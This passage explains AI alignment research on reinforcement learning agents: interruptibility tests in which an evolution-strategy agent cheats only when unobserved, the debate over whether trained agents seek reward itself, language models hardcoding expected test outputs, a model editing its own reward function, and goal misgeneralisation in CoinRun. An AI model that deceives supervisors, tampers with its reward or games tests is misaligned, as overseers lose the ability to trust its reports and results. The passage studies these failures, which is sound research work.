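A further test shows why Q-learning is interruptible. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and cheating earned more reward than doing the task honestly in both. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and, if it cheated there, aborted the real task with a reward of −3. The agent trained with Q-learning chose reality, cheated in both settings and was caught. The agent trained with an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, did not cheat in the simulation but did in reality. Both results occurred in all 100 training runs.

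Q-learning ignores interruptions because it solves a different problem, in which nobody overrides its actions. That can be useful, and Langlois and Everitt consider its open cheating arguably preferable to the evolution strategy's deception. But for the same reason, Q-learning also ignored damage to itself. In another small grid, it drank whisky for a small reward, even though this made most of its later actions random.

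### Will a trained agent pursue reward itself?

A more alarming argument is based on the same theorems, under which training converges to the policy that collects the most reward. On this argument, if an agent could collect more reward by tampering with the source of its reward than by doing its task, it would learn to tamper.

In the fault example, suppose the agent could make its reward counter show +100 at every step. With γ = 0.9 this would be worth 1,000, compared with about 10 for running the machine properly, so the optimal policy is to tamper with the counter. An exploring agent soon tries this if it takes one action, but an ε-greedy agent will practically never find it if it takes 20 particular non-greedy actions in a row.

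Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) centers on this gap in exploration. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent in the real world explores that way, and the convergence theorems don't establish whether it will tamper. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

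Turner also argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations it used to recognise and move the rubbish. Thoughts about the reward button get stronger only if they helped produce the rewarded actions. A robot that later understands the button might refuse to press it, because pressing it would change the robot's goals and leave less rubbish in the bin.

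#### Objections

In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that the task and the reward must agree perfectly in training for incomplete exploration to explain why an agent would learn to value the task instead of the reward. Suppose human raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer to a correct one in 1% of tasks. A policy that aims at their approval then earns more reward than one that aims at correct answers, and the agent can discover this without ever trying to tamper with its reward. Steven Byrnes replies that an agent may settle on the task as its goal early, while task and reward still coincide, and that features of the training algorithm may outweigh a slightly higher reward later.

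Another objection is that an agent can choose actions it has never tried. Oliver Sourbut agrees that training can't directly reinforce an untried action, but points out that a neural network generalises from other actions. He also doubts that the first very capable systems will learn only from sampled actions, because several of DeepMind's successes also used a model to look ahead. If such a model predicts a reward of +100 per step after tampering, an agent that ranks plans by predicted reward can tamper at the first opportunity.

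Turner's essay is about model-free methods such as PPO, and Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised planner, maximises reward by construction. The disagreement is partly about which methods resemble future systems. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

#### What trained agents have done

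In one of the grids that Leike and colleagues built, agents were supposed to water tomatoes but could modify their own observations instead. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to do that. Agents could easily discover tampering through random exploration, so the result doesn't contradict Turner's argument, but it shows how much that argument depends on agents not having the opportunity to tamper during training.

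Language models in 2025 often passed programming tests by unintended means, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. This form of reward hacking fits Christiano's point that agents learn to exploit differences between the reward and the intended task, but it doesn't show that the models value reward itself. A model may aim only to pass the tests, and if it writes that it wants "higher reward", it may just mean that it wants to do well.

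Direct tampering appears to be much rarer. Anthropic trained a language model on tasks that led step by step towards editing its own reward function, and the model edited it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This result supports Turner's argument, although even a low rate could produce many cases of tampering if a model were widely used.

Turner has since withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, which assumed that an agent learns about reward only after its goals have formed. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't produce it.

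Turner is right that the convergence theorems don't show that trained agents will tamper, but the theorems don't rule it out either. An agent that never tampered in training never received a penalty for it, so whether it tampers when it gets the chance depends on how it generalises.

### A mistake or a wrong goal?

An agent can get a near-optimal score in training without learning the intended goal, as in the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test of how well agents handle new levels. The character starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. With enough levels and training, agents learned a near-optimal policy for all levels of this kind.

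In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels with PPO and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of these coins were probably on the agent's way.

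"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every training level, so longer training on those levels doesn't favour either goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents' behaviour improved greatly, and larger shares helped more. If running right misses about 45% of moved coins, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward when 2% of levels are randomised, and that loss was enough to favour the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level also worked, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

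A little variety in training isn't always enough to change what agents learn. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a growing region around it, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice follows from the reward, because nothing in the training data determines whether colour or shape matters.

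#### Why error bounds miss the difference

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues something else. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first probability averages over possible goals R, each with a prior weight η(R), and the second averages over fixed policies d that needn't pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second on average. In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one that got lost. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

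Value-error bounds measure only lost reward, so they don't distinguish a CoinRun agent that dies at the first obstacle from one that runs past the coin. Both earn 0 instead of 10. The bounds also give no guarantee for levels where the coin isn't at the end, since the training data contain no such levels. The agent's behaviour there depends on which parts of the task the data did cover. CoinRun agents had practised jumping and dodging in many levels, so those skills carried over, but the coin had always been at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states.

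Even correct value estimates might not stop an agent from pursuing the wrong goal. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting only the critic's estimates would not necessarily have changed where the agent went.
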